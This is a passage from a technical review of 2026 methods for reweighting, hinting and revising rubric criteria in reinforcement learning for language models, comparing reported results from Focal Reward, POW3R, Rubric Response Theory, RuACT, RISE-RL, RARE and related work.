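A fixed weight stays the same whether 5% or 95% of answers meet its criterion. Several methods from 2026 recalculate the weights from the model's current answers, but they differ in which criteria get more weight. Focal Reward favors criteria that even the better answers miss, while POW3R favors criteria that some current answers meet and others miss. Rubric Response Theory replaces the weighted sum with an estimate of each answer's overall quality.

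### Focal Reward

Huang and colleagues start from the fixed-weight reward in their baseline runs, where an answer earns points for beating the others in its group. They then estimate how well the group satisfies each criterion, counting the better answers more heavily. With $R_i$ for the fixed-weight reward and $s_{ij}$ for the judge's score from 0 to 10,

$$r_i=\frac{e^{R_i/T}}{\sum_m e^{R_m/T}}\qquad\qquad P_j=\sum_i r_i\,\frac{s_{ij}}{10}$$

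The result $P_j$ is the criterion's saturation, which ranges from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues set $T$ to 10. At that setting, if eight answers form a strict ranking with only clear wins, the best answer supplies 34% of the estimate and the worst supplies 2%.

The new weight multiplies the old one by a power of the remaining headroom:

$$w'_j\propto w_j\,(1-P_j)^{\gamma}$$

With the default $\gamma=2$, halving a criterion's headroom cuts its weight to a quarter. The method then rescales the weights to keep their total constant. It repeats this for every group, using scores the judge has already given.

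Suppose a judge gives four invented answers to the ibuprofen question these scores.

| Criterion | Old weight | A | B | C | D | Saturation | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises seeing a clinician | 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Mentions blood pressure | 2 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| States the kidney risk | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.34 | 8.71 |
| Makes no false dosing claim | 3 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
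| **Average with old weights** | | 6.7 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 4.7 | | |
| **Average with new weights** | | 3.8 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | | |

The old weights rank A first, but the new ones rank C first because it explains the kidney risk best. After the pairwise comparisons, C's advantage rises from +0.53 to +1.39, and A's falls from +1.07 to +0.23.

C also has the worst dosing score. Because most answers do well on dosing, that criterion's weight falls from 30% to 6%, and the update now favors C. The weight would recover only after dosing errors became common.

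### Effects on hard and easy criteria

The next table compares models trained with fixed weights and with Focal Reward, on the same groups of criteria as before.

| Prompts | Model | Mean score, hard | Pass rate, hard | Pass rate, easy | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.24 → 5.71 | 39.2% → 47.4% | 88.6% → 88.2% | −20% |
| General | Qwen3-8B | 4.82 → 5.18 | 35.9% → 42.6% | 87.9% → 87.6% | −26% |
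| General | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4.27 → 4.56 | 29.4% → 34.5% | 88.1% → 87.8% | −32% |
| Science | Qwen2.5-7B | 6.22 → 6.63 | 39.0% → 49.4% | 89.3% → 90.1% | −18% |
| Science | Qwen3-8B | 4.92 → 5.34 | 41.6% → 49.2% | 88.4% → 89.0% | −17% |
| Science | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4.85 → 5.18 | 38.4% → 47.5% | 88.7% → 89.2% | −18% |

Pass rates rose by 5 to 10 points on hard criteria and changed by less than one point on easy criteria. Mean scores on medium criteria barely changed. Regression to the mean can't explain the difference, because both trained models were graded on the same criteria. The extra gain is also unlikely to have come from padding, because the answers were shorter. Still, more than half of the answers failed the hard criteria in every run.

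Focal Reward has two versions, one that starts from equal weights and one that starts from GPT-4o's weights. On the outside benchmarks, the better of the two beat the best fixed rule by an average of 2.2, 1.4 and 2.5 points for the three models. Both versions ended with very similar distributions of weight across levels of headroom (a cosine similarity of about 0.9), so the method largely overrides the original judgment of importance.

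Huang and colleagues also removed parts of the method, using Qwen2.5-7B and the four general benchmarks.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights | 46.15 |
| Focal Reward | 48.62 |
| Focal weights frozen at their first values | 46.04 |
| Saturation averaged equally over all answers | 46.70 |

Frozen focal weights did no better than equal weights, so the benefit seems to depend on keeping the weights current. The last row is harder to interpret. In the ibuprofen example, averaging equally over all answers would give the kidney warning 86.5% of the weight instead of 87.1%. A change that small seems unlikely to lower the score by two benchmark points, so part of the gap may be chance. Huang and colleagues repeated the evaluations but do not report how much the scores vary between training runs.

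The main example is the request to pretend to be a man living in the UK. Training with fixed weights produced a third-person profile. Early in training, the first-person rule had a saturation of 0.55, compared with 0.80 to 0.92 for the other five criteria. Focal Reward raised the rule's weight from 37.5% to 78.2%, and the best answer after training was in the first person.

The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the different outcome may have had another cause. The fixed weights already favored a clear first-person answer, and a saturation of 0.55 on a yes-or-no rule means that roughly half of the answers, with better answers counted more heavily, already followed the rule.

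In a second example, which fits the argument better, a user wants help writing a story about a cursed artifact, and one criterion is whether the answer suggests ways to develop it. That criterion had 11.1% of the weight and a saturation of 0.46, while the others were at 0.86 or above. Focal Reward raised its weight to 72.5%. After training, the best answer scored 10.0 on it, compared with 0.9 under fixed weights, and lost at most 0.4 points on any other criterion.

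### Do fixed sums keep rewarding saturated criteria?

Huang and colleagues argue that a sum with fixed weights keeps rewarding criteria that the model already satisfies. Tyagi and colleagues point out that a criterion every answer meets cancels out of the advantage. Both claims can be true because the papers score criteria differently.

Tyagi and colleagues use yes-or-no verdicts, so a saturated criterion gives every answer the same score. Huang and colleagues use them only for firm rules and convert each verdict to 10 or 0. Their judge rates general qualities such as clarity and depth from 0 to 10, and those ratings can still differ between answers when the average is 9.5. Suppose clear writing has a weight of 6 and the kidney warning has a weight of 4.

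| Scoring | Clear writing, A and B | Kidney risk, A and B | Winner, fixed weights | Winner, Focal Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | yes, yes | no, yes | B | B |
| Ten points | 10, 9 | 2, 3 | A (6.8 to 6.6) | B |
| Ten points | 10, 9 | 2, 2 | A (6.8 to 6.2) | A |

In the first row, the answers tie on clear writing, so the kidney warning determines which one scores higher. In the second, a one-point difference on a criterion near its maximum score outweighs a one-point difference on the kidney risk. This is the problem Huang and colleagues describe, and reweighting fixes it. In the third row, reweighting doesn't change the rewards because the answers tie on the kidney risk. It shrinks A's lead, but any lead below one point earns the same reward.

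A single criterion usually has little influence when its scores are near the maximum. If half of the answers score 9 and half score 10, the standard deviation is 0.5 points, while a hard criterion might have a standard deviation of 2 points. But if five equally weighted quality criteria each have a standard deviation of 0.5 and rise and fall together, their sum has a standard deviation of 2.5. A fixed sum is therefore most likely to reward extra polish when a rubric has many overlapping quality criteria and the judge rates them on a scale.

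The two papers also use "saturated" differently. Huang and colleagues apply it to criteria with a high average score. In their runs, about 12% of answers still failed the easy ones. At that rate, even yes-or-no verdicts would differ within about two thirds of groups of eight answers.

### POW3R

Tyagi and colleagues designed POW3R for yes-or-no verdicts. When they sampled groups of answers from two untrained models, 17–26% of criteria were saturated and 20–33% were unreached. Together, these criteria held 45–51% of the weight.

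POW3R multiplies each human weight by a factor that reflects how much the verdicts vary. If a share $p_j$ of the group meets a criterion, the spread of its verdicts is $g_j=\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}$, apart from a tiny constant. The method compares this with the weighted average spread $\bar g$ in the same category, such as completeness or accuracy:

$$\hat\alpha_j=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\frac{g_j}{\bar g},\quad\text{limited to between 0.67 and 1.5}$$

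The factor starts at 1 and moves a fifth of the way towards this target after each pass through the training data. Each category counts equally in the reward, whatever the factors are. The factors apply only during training, and evaluation always uses the original human weights.

In an offline test, POW3R cut the share of weight on saturated and unreached criteria by 8 to 12 percentage points and widened the spread of rewards within groups by 25 to 37%. Neither change matters much by itself, because criteria that give every response in a group the same verdict already cancel out, and GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.

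After that rescaling, criteria that about half of the answers meet still gain influence over those that few or nearly all meet. A category with many unanimous verdicts also still gains influence relative to other categories, because its few informative criteria receive more of the category's weight.

The next table gives scores on 500 difficult HealthBench conversations, averaged over three training runs.

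| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.0 | 27.8 | 24.3 |
| All criteria or nothing | 27.8 | 27.9 | 24.2 |
| Weighted sum | 29.6 | 29.9 | 25.4 |
| Weighted sum, equal categories | 30.5 | 30.7 | 27.1 |
| POW3R | 32.7 | 31.5 | 28.1 |

POW3R beat the weighted sum by 1.6 to 3.1 points, but part of that gain came from giving the categories equal weight. The changing factors added 0.8 to 2.2 points. On a set of image questions with human-written rubrics, they added about one point for each of three models. The models learned almost nothing from the all-or-nothing reward, as expected from the arithmetic for strict rules.

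Tyagi and colleagues do not break down these results by difficulty. Style improved least of the categories on the image questions. They attribute this to the model already meeting most style criteria, but its style scores were only around 50%, similar to the other categories. Perhaps it almost always met some style criteria and almost never met others, which would also leave little variation.

The paper also reports faster learning on the image questions, where POW3R reached a validation score of 46% by step 83, while the weighted sum took until step 249 and the version with equal categories until step 332. The factors are unlikely to explain this. The published settings imply at most 32 prompts per step, so by step 83 the model had seen no more than about 2,700 of the 8,000 training prompts. If the factors change only after a full pass, as the paper describes, they were all still 1 at that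 point and POW3R was identical to the version with equal categories. Its early lead would then be due to chance.

### Rubric Response Theory

Yazdani and colleagues turn their model from educational testing into a reward. A small network reads the prompt and the criterion and predicts the difficulty $b_j$ and discrimination $a_j$. The chance of meeting a criterion is again a rising curve in $a_j(z-b_j)$, here the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$. The reward is the quality $z$ that best explains all of the answer's verdicts:

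$$\hat z_i=\arg\max_z\Big[\sum_{j\,\text{met}}\log\Phi(a_j(z-b_j))+\sum_{j\,\text{missed}}\log\big(1-\Phi(a_j(z-b_j))\big)-\frac{z^2}{2}\Big]$$

The last term keeps estimates close to zero when there is little evidence. After each training step, the network adjusts its predictions to fit the latest verdicts.

Under this model, surprising verdicts move the estimate most. If an answer had a 10% chance of meeting a criterion, meeting it moves the estimate nine times as much as failing it would. At a 90% chance, the ratio is reversed. The choice of curve also matters, because with the common logistic curve, two answers that meet the same number of equally discriminating criteria would always tie, however hard those criteria were.

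The four answers from the comparison of fixed rules show the effect. Answer A met every criterion except the kidney warning. B met the clinician advice and the blood-pressure remark, C the kidney warning and the dosing criterion, and D the clinician advice and the dosing criterion. The table below calculates each criterion's difficulty from its starting rate used earlier (90%, 50%, 5% and 70%) and gives all four a discrimination of 1.

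| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward with equal weights | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Estimated quality | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Advantage with equal weights | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Advantage from estimated quality | +1.72 | −0.71 | −0.35 | −0.66 |

C moves ahead of B and D because it met the hardest criterion. But it also missed the easiest one, which lowers its reward nearly as much as meeting the hardest raises it, so its advantage is still negative. The reward does not use human weights. C came first with the importance weights from the earlier table.

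### Which criteria gain influence?

DIVA, another method that Yazdani and colleagues tested, weights each criterion by the variance of its verdicts, $p_j(1-p_j)$. To compare the methods, suppose a rubric has three equally weighted yes-or-no criteria in one category, with satisfaction rates of 95%, 50% and 5%. The table shows each criterion's share of the reward's variance if the verdicts are independent. The POW3R row applies once the factors have fully adjusted, and the Rubric Response Theory row is an approximation for answers of similar quality.

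| Method | Met by 95% | Met by 50% | Met by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights | 13.8% | 72.5% | 13.8% |
| POW3R | 7.0% | 86.1% | 7.0% |
| DIVA | 0.7% | 98.6% | 0.7% |
| Rubric Response Theory | 20.6% | 58.7% | 20.6% |
| Focal Reward | 0.0% | 28.8% | 71.2% |

POW3R and DIVA halve or nearly eliminate the hard criterion's influence, while Focal Reward multiplies it by five. So although POW3R presents its method as a fix for wasted weight, the method does not help hard criteria catch up while scores on easier ones still vary. It may still raise the total score faster, since criteria with pass rates near 50% provide the most feedback.

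Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with every method in the table except Focal Reward. Each score below is the share of rubric points earned, averaged over four datasets.

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 70.0% |
| DIVA | 73.1% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 73.8% |
| POW3R | 74.7% |
| Rubric Response Theory, network frozen | 75.2% |
| Rubric Response Theory, network updated | 75.5% |

Freezing the network lowered the score by only 0.3 points, whereas freezing Focal Reward's weights removed all of its benefit. This may be because focal weights reflect what the model can do at one moment, while a criterion's relative difficulty changes more slowly. When Yazdani and colleagues replaced the network's predictions with difficulties calculated from pass rates, the score was 73.8% or 73.9%, no better than ordinary GRPO. Pass rates from eight answers are noisy. For criteria with intermediate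 pass rates, the majority verdict differed between two sets of eight answers more than a quarter of the time.

They also sorted the medical and science criteria into four bands each by the untrained model's pass rates. Rubric Response Theory beat ordinary GRPO by 2.8 to 5.6 points in all the medium, hard and very hard bands and in one of the two easy bands. The gains were therefore broad rather than concentrated in the hardest criteria.

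This advantage did not carry over to other models. Averaged over the four datasets, the share of criteria met was 0.2 points lower than with ordinary GRPO for Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points higher for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each result comes from one training run, so the 1.7-point gain for Qwen3.5-4B could be partly luck.

The effect on length was more consistent. The typical answer was shorter than under GRPO for every model and dataset. For Qwen3.5-2B, typical length grew by 22% during training, compared with 134% under GRPO, and the score was nearly the same.

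### What reweighting cannot do for unreached criteria

None of these weighting rules can create a success for the model to learn from. If a criterion is judged yes or no and none of the sampled responses meets it, they all get the same score on it, so it cancels out when the responses are compared, whatever its weight.

Huang and colleagues' theoretical case for Focal Reward leaves out this situation. They prove that the best weights grow with headroom, but they assume that a criterion's useful signal does too. A yes-or-no criterion that no answer meets has full headroom and no signal. Reweighting can only amplify an existing signal, but a ten-point scale can create one by letting training favor an answer that scores 3 over one that scores 1.

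Rubric Response Theory can use unanimous verdicts to adjust the distances between answers, but not to tell which answer came closer to meeting the criterion. Two answers with identical verdicts always receive the same reward.

### When a criterion is hard for the wrong reason

A low satisfaction rate may mean that the model lacks a skill. It may also mean that the criterion is ambiguous, medically wrong or impossible for the judge to check, and the weighting rules can't distinguish between these cases.

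Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. Good answers meet each of the first nine 90% of the time, but the judge misreads the tenth and passes a random 10% of answers on it. Focal Reward would raise the tenth criterion's share of the weight from 10% to about 90%. In 57% of groups of eight answers, at least one would pass it by chance, and training would then reinforce whatever else those answers contained. If the criterion rewarded something harmful, such as an unsafe dose, the method would push the model towards it just as strongly.

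POW3R's limits make this less dangerous. Even if the bad criterion's factor rose to 1.5 and all the others fell to 0.67, it would hold only about 20% of the weight. But on a settled criterion, random verdicts vary more than reliable ones, so rules based on variance also tend to favor criteria with random verdicts.

Yazdani and colleagues tested this by flipping verdicts at random on 30% of the criteria. They measured how closely the resulting advantages matched those from the original verdicts, where 100% is a perfect match. The table shows the middle of three noise levels.

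| Reward | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Share of criteria met | 49.7% | 43.4% |
| Weighted sum | 47.7% | 42.3% |
| POW3R | 44.1% | 38.8% |
| DIVA | 38.8% | 32.5% |
| Rubric Response Theory | 55.7% | 50.4% |

POW3R and DIVA amplified the errors, while Rubric Response Theory reduced their effect by giving less weight to verdicts that didn't fit the pattern of the others. But it did slightly worse than a plain count when the judge was too lenient towards longer answers. That error shifts many verdicts in the same direction, so a longer answer looks better overall. These tests estimated difficulty and discrimination separately for each rubric instead of using the network, and they did not include Focal Reward.

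A better remedy for a faulty criterion is to rewrite it. *MetaRubric* describes a method that revises criteria in response to the policy's errors while preserving the original rubric's intent. The method also adjusts the weights of groups of criteria. A developer without such a system can have a second judge and a domain expert check the criteria whose weights have risen most, before more training amplifies a mistake.

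## What helps when every answer fails or every answer passes a criterion?

Reweighting a criterion works only if the answers in the group differ on it. If all eight answers leave out the kidney warning, training first has to get the model to include it in some of them. When all eight advise seeing a clinician, the grading has to distinguish how well each one does so. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 create these differences by adding missed criteria to the prompt, splitting criteria that every answer meets, or rewriting the rubric as the policy changes.

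### Putting the missed criterion in the prompt

*RuACT* tested whether a model is unable to meet criteria that all its answers fail, or just rarely meets them unprompted. The test used 100 criteria that none of eight answers from an untrained Qwen3-4B had met. New answers to the same prompts met them 1.13% of the time. Adding the criterion to the prompt raised the rate to 91.25%. Adding generic instructions raised it only to 3.38%, though these were not matched to the criteria in length.

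The model can therefore usually write what the criterion requires, even though it seldom does. However, it may be copying a fact that the criterion states, such as the X-linked recessive inheritance pattern in the ammonia case. A criterion that requires practical travel precautions reveals much less of the answer, and the test does not separate the two kinds of criteria.

### Teaching the model to answer without the hint

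Real users do not supply a rubric, so the model has to learn to produce the behavior from the ordinary prompt. *RuACT* starts with the usual eight answers and picks the unreached criteria with the largest weights, up to three. It appends them to the prompt as a hint, and the policy writes one more answer. If the hinted answer earns a higher total reward than any of the eight ordinary ones, *RuACT* goes on to the teaching step. Otherwise, it applies only the normal GRPO update for that prompt.

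The teaching step does not train on the hinted answer. It takes the best of the eight ordinary answers and calculates, at each token, which next tokens the policy considers likely with and without the hint. Training then moves the probabilities without the hint, $p_t$, towards those with it, $q_t$:

$$\ell=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_v q_t(v)\log\frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

Here $v$ runs over possible next tokens and $T$ is the number of tokens compared. Suppose the best ordinary answer to the ibuprofen question begins "Ibuprofen can". The policy might give "injure" a 40% probability of coming next with the kidney criterion in the prompt, and 1% without it. The loss there is large, so training raises the 1%. Training changes little where the two sets of probabilities already agree. This works even when all eight answers have the same verdict, because the signal comes from differences between the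 two sets of probabilities rather than differences between rewards.

The method checks the total reward because a hint can improve three criteria but worsen others. An answer that concentrates on the kidneys might omit the blood-pressure remark or add a false dose. Of 10,780 hinted answers, 44.86% beat all eight ordinary answers. If hints had no effect, at most one in nine would be expected to do so, so the hints helped. The share fell from 50.69% in the first 50 steps to 42.61% in the last 50, as hints improved less on what the policy already wrote.

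A version that used only the teaching step scored 38.57 on HealthBench with this check and 37.45 without it, while its score on prompts like those in training stayed the same. Each version was trained once, so the difference is only suggestive. The check also relies on the training judge, so a hinted answer that exploits the judge's mistakes can pass it.

### How many criteria the policy recovered

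*RuACT* tracked 931 criteria that no answer met at first, and tested the policy without hints each time. It counted a criterion as recovered if at least one of eight answers met it. By step 200, ordinary GRPO had recovered 35.02% of the criteria. Adding the teaching step raised this to 38.78%, and the full method, which also splits saturated criteria, raised it to 42.86%, or about 73 more criteria than GRPO.

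The full method raised scores by an average of 5.5 points on criteria that the untrained model could meet with a hint, and by 1.1 points on the others. This supports the idea that hints mainly make the model regularly do what it could already do. In the ammonia case, all eight answers met four of the five criteria that the untrained model had always missed, and six met the fifth.

The 931 criteria came from training prompts, so the model may have learned some of them directly. On 21,500 criteria from test prompts, the full method reduced the share of unreached criteria by only 1.93 points more than GRPO did. Splitting saturated criteria achieved 1.32 points alone, although it doesn't train the model on unreached ones. Some of the improvement must therefore come from generally better or longer answers. The full method produced longer answers than GRPO as training went on.

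Qwen3-4B averaged 59.12 across four medical and scientific benchmarks with the full method, 56.52 with GRPO and 57.28 with a reweighting rule inspired by POW3R. On the two medical benchmarks, the much simpler change of discarding groups in which all answers had the same total reward came close to the full method, averaging 47.78 compared with 48.23. GRPO averaged 45.59 on those two benchmarks.

### Learning from the hinted answers themselves

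RISE-RL, the method from Hou and colleagues, also puts missed criteria into the prompt, but it can include criteria that some answers pass. It multiplies each criterion's weight by the number of answers that fail it and picks the five criteria with the highest scores. In the four-answer table from the first section, the kidney warning would score 4 × 4 = 16, the dosing criterion 3 × 2 = 6, and the blood-pressure criterion 2 × 2 = 4.

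The policy then writes eight hinted answers. RISE-RL keeps those that score above the average of the ordinary answers on the complete rubric, a lower bar than beating the best one. It removes the hint from the prompt and trains the policy to reproduce the kept answers, giving more weight to those with larger gains in reward. If the policy gives a token probability $p$ without the hint, the loss for that token is

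$$-\log\frac{p}{p+0.1}$$

Its gradient is the ordinary imitation gradient multiplied by $0.1/(p+0.1)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. A token at 1% gets 91% of the usual update, and a token at 90% gets 10%. Training therefore concentrates on tokens that the policy would be unlikely to write without the hint. The hinted answers are not part of the GRPO group, so they do not change the advantages of the ordinary answers.

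Hou and colleagues use hints only early in training. They report when they stopped giving hints for three runs, in each case after 60 or 80 steps. The next table compares RISE-RL with ordinary training on the 16 health questions described earlier, using answers written without hints.

| Step | Difficult, ordinary | Difficult, RISE-RL | Well-satisfied, ordinary | Well-satisfied, RISE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
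| 100 | 16.05% | 15.66% | 78.10% | 76.52% |
| 200 | 21.08% | 22.04% | 81.05% | 78.07% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 33.11% | 82.52% | 86.15% |

At step 200, RISE-RL was one point ahead on difficult criteria and three points behind on well-satisfied ones. By step 300 it led on both, and it led on difficult criteria in 13 of the 16 questions. In the pregnancy case, all eight answers then met the disclaimer criterion, compared with three under ordinary training.

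At step 300, RISE-RL had closed 10% of the headroom that ordinary training left on difficult criteria and 21% of the headroom it left on well-satisfied ones, so the extra gain was not concentrated on difficult criteria. Most of the lead also appeared surprisingly late, more than 100 steps after hints stopped, if they stopped as early in this run as in the others. Early hints may have given GRPO rare successes to build on, but the difference could also be due to chance, because each method was run only once.

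RISE-RL's advantage over ordinary training was smaller on the whole HealthBench benchmark. With Qwen3-4B, RISE-RL scored 52.32 and ordinary training scored 52.00, although the share of all criteria met on the 16 questions at step 300 was 7 points higher with RISE-RL. With Qwen3-14B, RISE-RL scored 59.44 and ordinary training scored 57.92.

### Mixing hinted and ordinary answers

RuscaRL, a 2025 method from Zhou and colleagues, gives the model different amounts of the rubric as hints for different answers in the same GRPO group. Some answers get no hints, and the hints fade out as training proceeds. Hard criteria become informative because some answers now meet them, but the hints also distort the comparison between answers. If four hinted answers earn 0.8 and four unhinted ones earn 0.4, every unhinted answer has an advantage of −1, even if it was good for an answer written without hints.

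The evidence on RuscaRL conflicts. When Hou and colleagues ran it for 500 steps, the reward dropped abruptly once most of the hints were gone and never returned to its initial level with hints. Qwen3-4B trained this way averaged 48.16 over eight benchmarks, barely above its 47.24 before training and far below the 56.19 from ordinary rubric training. In the 200-step runs in *RuACT*, RuscaRL scored 56.79 on four benchmarks, slightly above GRPO's 56.52. Both comparisons come from researchers proposing a rival method, and their implementations differed.

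CriPO is closer to the teaching step in *RuACT*, which borrowed CriPO's idea of comparing probabilities along the best ordinary answer. In CriPO, the hinted policy receives criteria that the answers missed. CriPO also corrects advantages for criteria that the ordinary update would suppress. For example, the ordinary update would suppress the blood-pressure remark in answer C of the first section's table. *RuACT* lacks this correction, but it gives hints only for criteria that all eight answers fail, and it adds the check on total reward. No matched experiment compares the two methods.

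### Splitting a criterion that every answer meets

When a criterion is saturated, every answer shows the behavior, but the pass-or-fail verdict is too coarse to separate the answers. *RuACT* had an independent judge score each answer from 0 to 1 on the criterion. The scores differed within the group for 71% of saturated criteria, compared with 29% of unreached criteria, which every answer fails.

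The method therefore splits a saturated criterion, the parent, into finer ones, its children. A language model reads the prompt and the parent's text, but not the answers, and proposes up to five children. The judge checks the eight answers against each child, and the method keeps up to three children that some answers meet and others fail. If too few qualify, the language model proposes children one more time.

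The children share the parent's weight, so splitting does not make the topic more important. With $c_{ijk}=1$ if answer $i$ meets child $k$ of criterion $j$, and $m_j$ for the number of children kept, the criterion contributes

$$w_j\Big[\tfrac12\,s_{ij}+\frac{1}{2m_j}\sum_k c_{ijk}\Big]$$

to the reward before division by the rubric's total weight. Suppose every answer mentions that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, a criterion with a weight of 2. Two children might require the answer to say that ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril and to recommend measuring blood pressure at home. An answer that meets neither child gets 1 point, one that meets one gets 1.5, and one that meets both gets 2. Half of the weight still produces no signal, but the other half now does.

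A finer criterion can give answers different scores without reflecting which answers are better. To check for this, the researchers compared rewards with independent quality judgments on 300 new groups of answers. As a control, they replaced the matched child criteria with shuffled ones.

| Scoring | Pairs of answers with different rewards | Agreement with quality judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Parents only | 65.92% | 57.74% |
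| With matched children | 88.85% | 60.77% |
| With shuffled children | 90.44% | 53.62% |

Shuffled child criteria separated slightly more pairs than the parent criteria alone, but agreed less with the quality judgments. More variation in the reward is therefore not evidence of a better reward, including under reweighting rules that aim for a wider spread.

The agreement score counts a tie in reward as half right. By a rough calculation that excludes ties, the better answer received the higher reward in about 62% of pairs, both with and without matched children. Splitting criteria therefore ranks more pairs, with about the same modest reliability.

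*RuACT* tested every trained model on the same set of finer requirements, written by splitting 1,954 criteria that the untrained model had saturated. Splitting alone raised satisfaction of these requirements by 3.16 points more than GRPO did, the teaching step alone by 1.81 points more, and the full method by 2.73 points more. The same proposal model wrote both these requirements and the ones used in training, so the test may favor splitting.

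### Replacing criteria as the policy improves

*RARE*, a study of video scripts by Tian and colleagues, replaces the parent criterion rather than keeping it. GPT-5.4 looks for quality differences among the eight current scripts and rewrites up to three saturated criteria. The judge rescores the same scripts on the new criteria before the policy is updated. All other criteria, including unreached ones, stay the same.

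In one case, every script got full marks for including the elements the user requested. A new criterion tested whether the story explained its events. One script called its ghost a fear of failure but never explained the supernatural events, so it got zero. Another script kept full marks because its ending explained the earlier clues.

Tian and colleagues compared criteria that reward a desired quality with criteria that penalize a flaw seen in the scripts. The penalizing criteria restored variation in 78.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for the rewarding criteria. They also led to better scripts on twelve fixed measures. The average score across three video styles and four training runs was 75.80 with penalizing criteria, 73.96 with rewarding criteria and 71.98 with an unchanged rubric.

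All four groups of measures (fulfilling the request, coherence, practicality for filming and dramatic effect) improved in every style. GPT-5.4 both rewrote the criteria and graded the scripts, which could favor the method, but human raters also preferred the scripts from changing rubrics, choosing them in 38 of 60 pairs and those from fixed rubrics in 13.

The policy did not neglect the criteria that had been replaced. On newly written scripts, its average score on the old criteria rose from 94.3% at the end of the first pass to 95.7% at the end of training. Its average score on the replacements rose from 90.6% to 93.1%.

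A separate experiment better isolates the effect of revising a rubric. Some runs used one shared rubric for all prompts in a video style, and GPT-5.4 periodically revised it by making easy criteria stricter and replacing overly hard ones with observable prerequisites. At the first accepted revision, Tian and colleagues split training into two branches, one with the old rubric and one with the new. Both started from the same checkpoint, with the same data order and random state. The branch with the revised rubric scored 0.12 points higher on average after five steps and 0.79 points higher after 20, when it was ahead in all three styles.

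Since the branches differed only in the rubric, this is good evidence that the revision caused the lead. But the comparison covers only 20 steps and one revision per style. It also tests revising the shared rubric, not replacing saturated criteria for individual prompts, and does not separate the effect of stricter criteria from that of easier ones.

### Clarifying criteria without changing their meaning

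*MetaRubric* revises criteria for a different reason: to fix loose wording that lets a judge give Vacuous Credit. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". After each stage of training, a language model uses the policy's recent answers to propose a clearer wording. The method accepts the new wording only if the judge then agrees more closely with a reference panel on held-out answers and a separate review finds that the requirement has not changed.

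During training on HealthBench, the method revised 45.2% of 10,448 criteria at least once, and the average description grew from 40.8 to 46.3 words. Qwen3-4B scored 13.02 on the accuracy axis of HealthBench-Hard, compared with 10.56 under ordinary GRPO. Freezing the criteria's wording and weights while keeping the rest of the method lowered the score by 3.17 points, more than the 2.46-point gain over GRPO. Accuracy is the only axis reported, so it is unclear whether the revised criteria improved more than the others.

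The paper also trained a model from the start on the finished rubric. It reached 9.04, less than ordinary GRPO with the original rubric. Wording and weights suited to a late policy's errors may give an early policy little to learn from. All these figures come from single training runs, so a difference of 1.5 points could be partly chance.

### Adding criteria from comparisons

Online Rubrics Elicitation, the method from Rezaei and colleagues, adds new criteria to the rubric without changing the existing ones. At each step, a language model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one from the current policy and one from an earlier version. It lists differences that the rubric does not cover and turns them into weighted criteria. About eight new criteria remain for each prompt after duplicates are merged. A saturated criterion still does not distinguish between the answers in a group, but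 the new criteria provide other grounds for comparing them.

The new criteria often concerned evidence, practicality, organization and reasoning, and some discouraged excessive detail. Rezaei and colleagues tested the trained models only on the original human-written criteria. When the previous step's policy was used as the comparison, the model scored 63.2 on general prompts, against 61.0 with a fixed human-written rubric. On expert science and mathematics prompts, the scores were 41.5 and 39.2. Adding new criteria to the reward therefore improved overall performance on the original ones, but the results do not show which of the original criteria improved.

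Comparing pairs of answers was barely better on these criteria than writing new criteria from single answers, which scored 62.9 and 40.9. The advantage was clearer on outside benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, the win rate was 55.0% with pairs, 48.1% with single answers and 46.4% with the fixed rubric. The length-corrected win rate rose less, from 28.0% with the fixed rubric to 30.4% with pairs.

DR Tulu, a 2025 project by Shao and colleagues on training models for research tasks, also keeps the initial rubric and adds criteria from comparisons. Tian and colleagues adapted its approach to video scripts. In their version, a language model writes one to five new criteria each time a prompt comes up, and the method keeps up to five of the added criteria, choosing those whose scores vary most within the group. The resulting scripts averaged 70.37, below the 71.98 from a fixed rubric. Selecting by variation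 may favor criteria that the judge scores erratically, as some reweighting rules do. This result is only weak evidence of how DR Tulu performs on the research tasks it was designed for.

### What the extra signal costs

Hints can improve the rubric score while harming performance on other tests. In science, Hou and colleagues tried RISE-RL without discarding the hinted answers that scored below average. It scored 75.93 on ResearchQA, which uses rubrics, compared with 74.52 for ordinary training. But on the multiple-choice questions of GPQA-Diamond it scored 44.95, below ordinary training's 47.73. Choosing the five criteria at random also gave a higher score than ordinary training on ResearchQA (76.13) and a lower one on GPQA-Diamond (42.93). GPQA-Diamond scores for a single model often varied by about two points between evaluations, so only the larger drop, to 42.93, is fairly convincing.

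Continuing the hints for too long can also lower scores. In medicine, Qwen3-14B scored between 58.51 and 59.44 on HealthBench when the hints stopped at any tested point between steps 20 and 100. It scored 55.96 when the hints continued throughout training, which was lower than the 57.92 it scored when trained without hints.

The added computation varies widely. Replacing saturated criteria in *RARE* required only 3.9% more judge calls, because one call rescored all eight scripts, and the same number of extra calls to the model that rewrote the criteria. Splitting saturated criteria into narrower ones took more computation in *RuACT*. Its judge checked 93,523 proposed narrower criteria on eight answers each, which added roughly 76% to the verdicts needed for the 122,768 original criteria in an ordinary run of the same length. For 64.10% of the proposed criteria, all eight answers still passed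 or all eight still failed.

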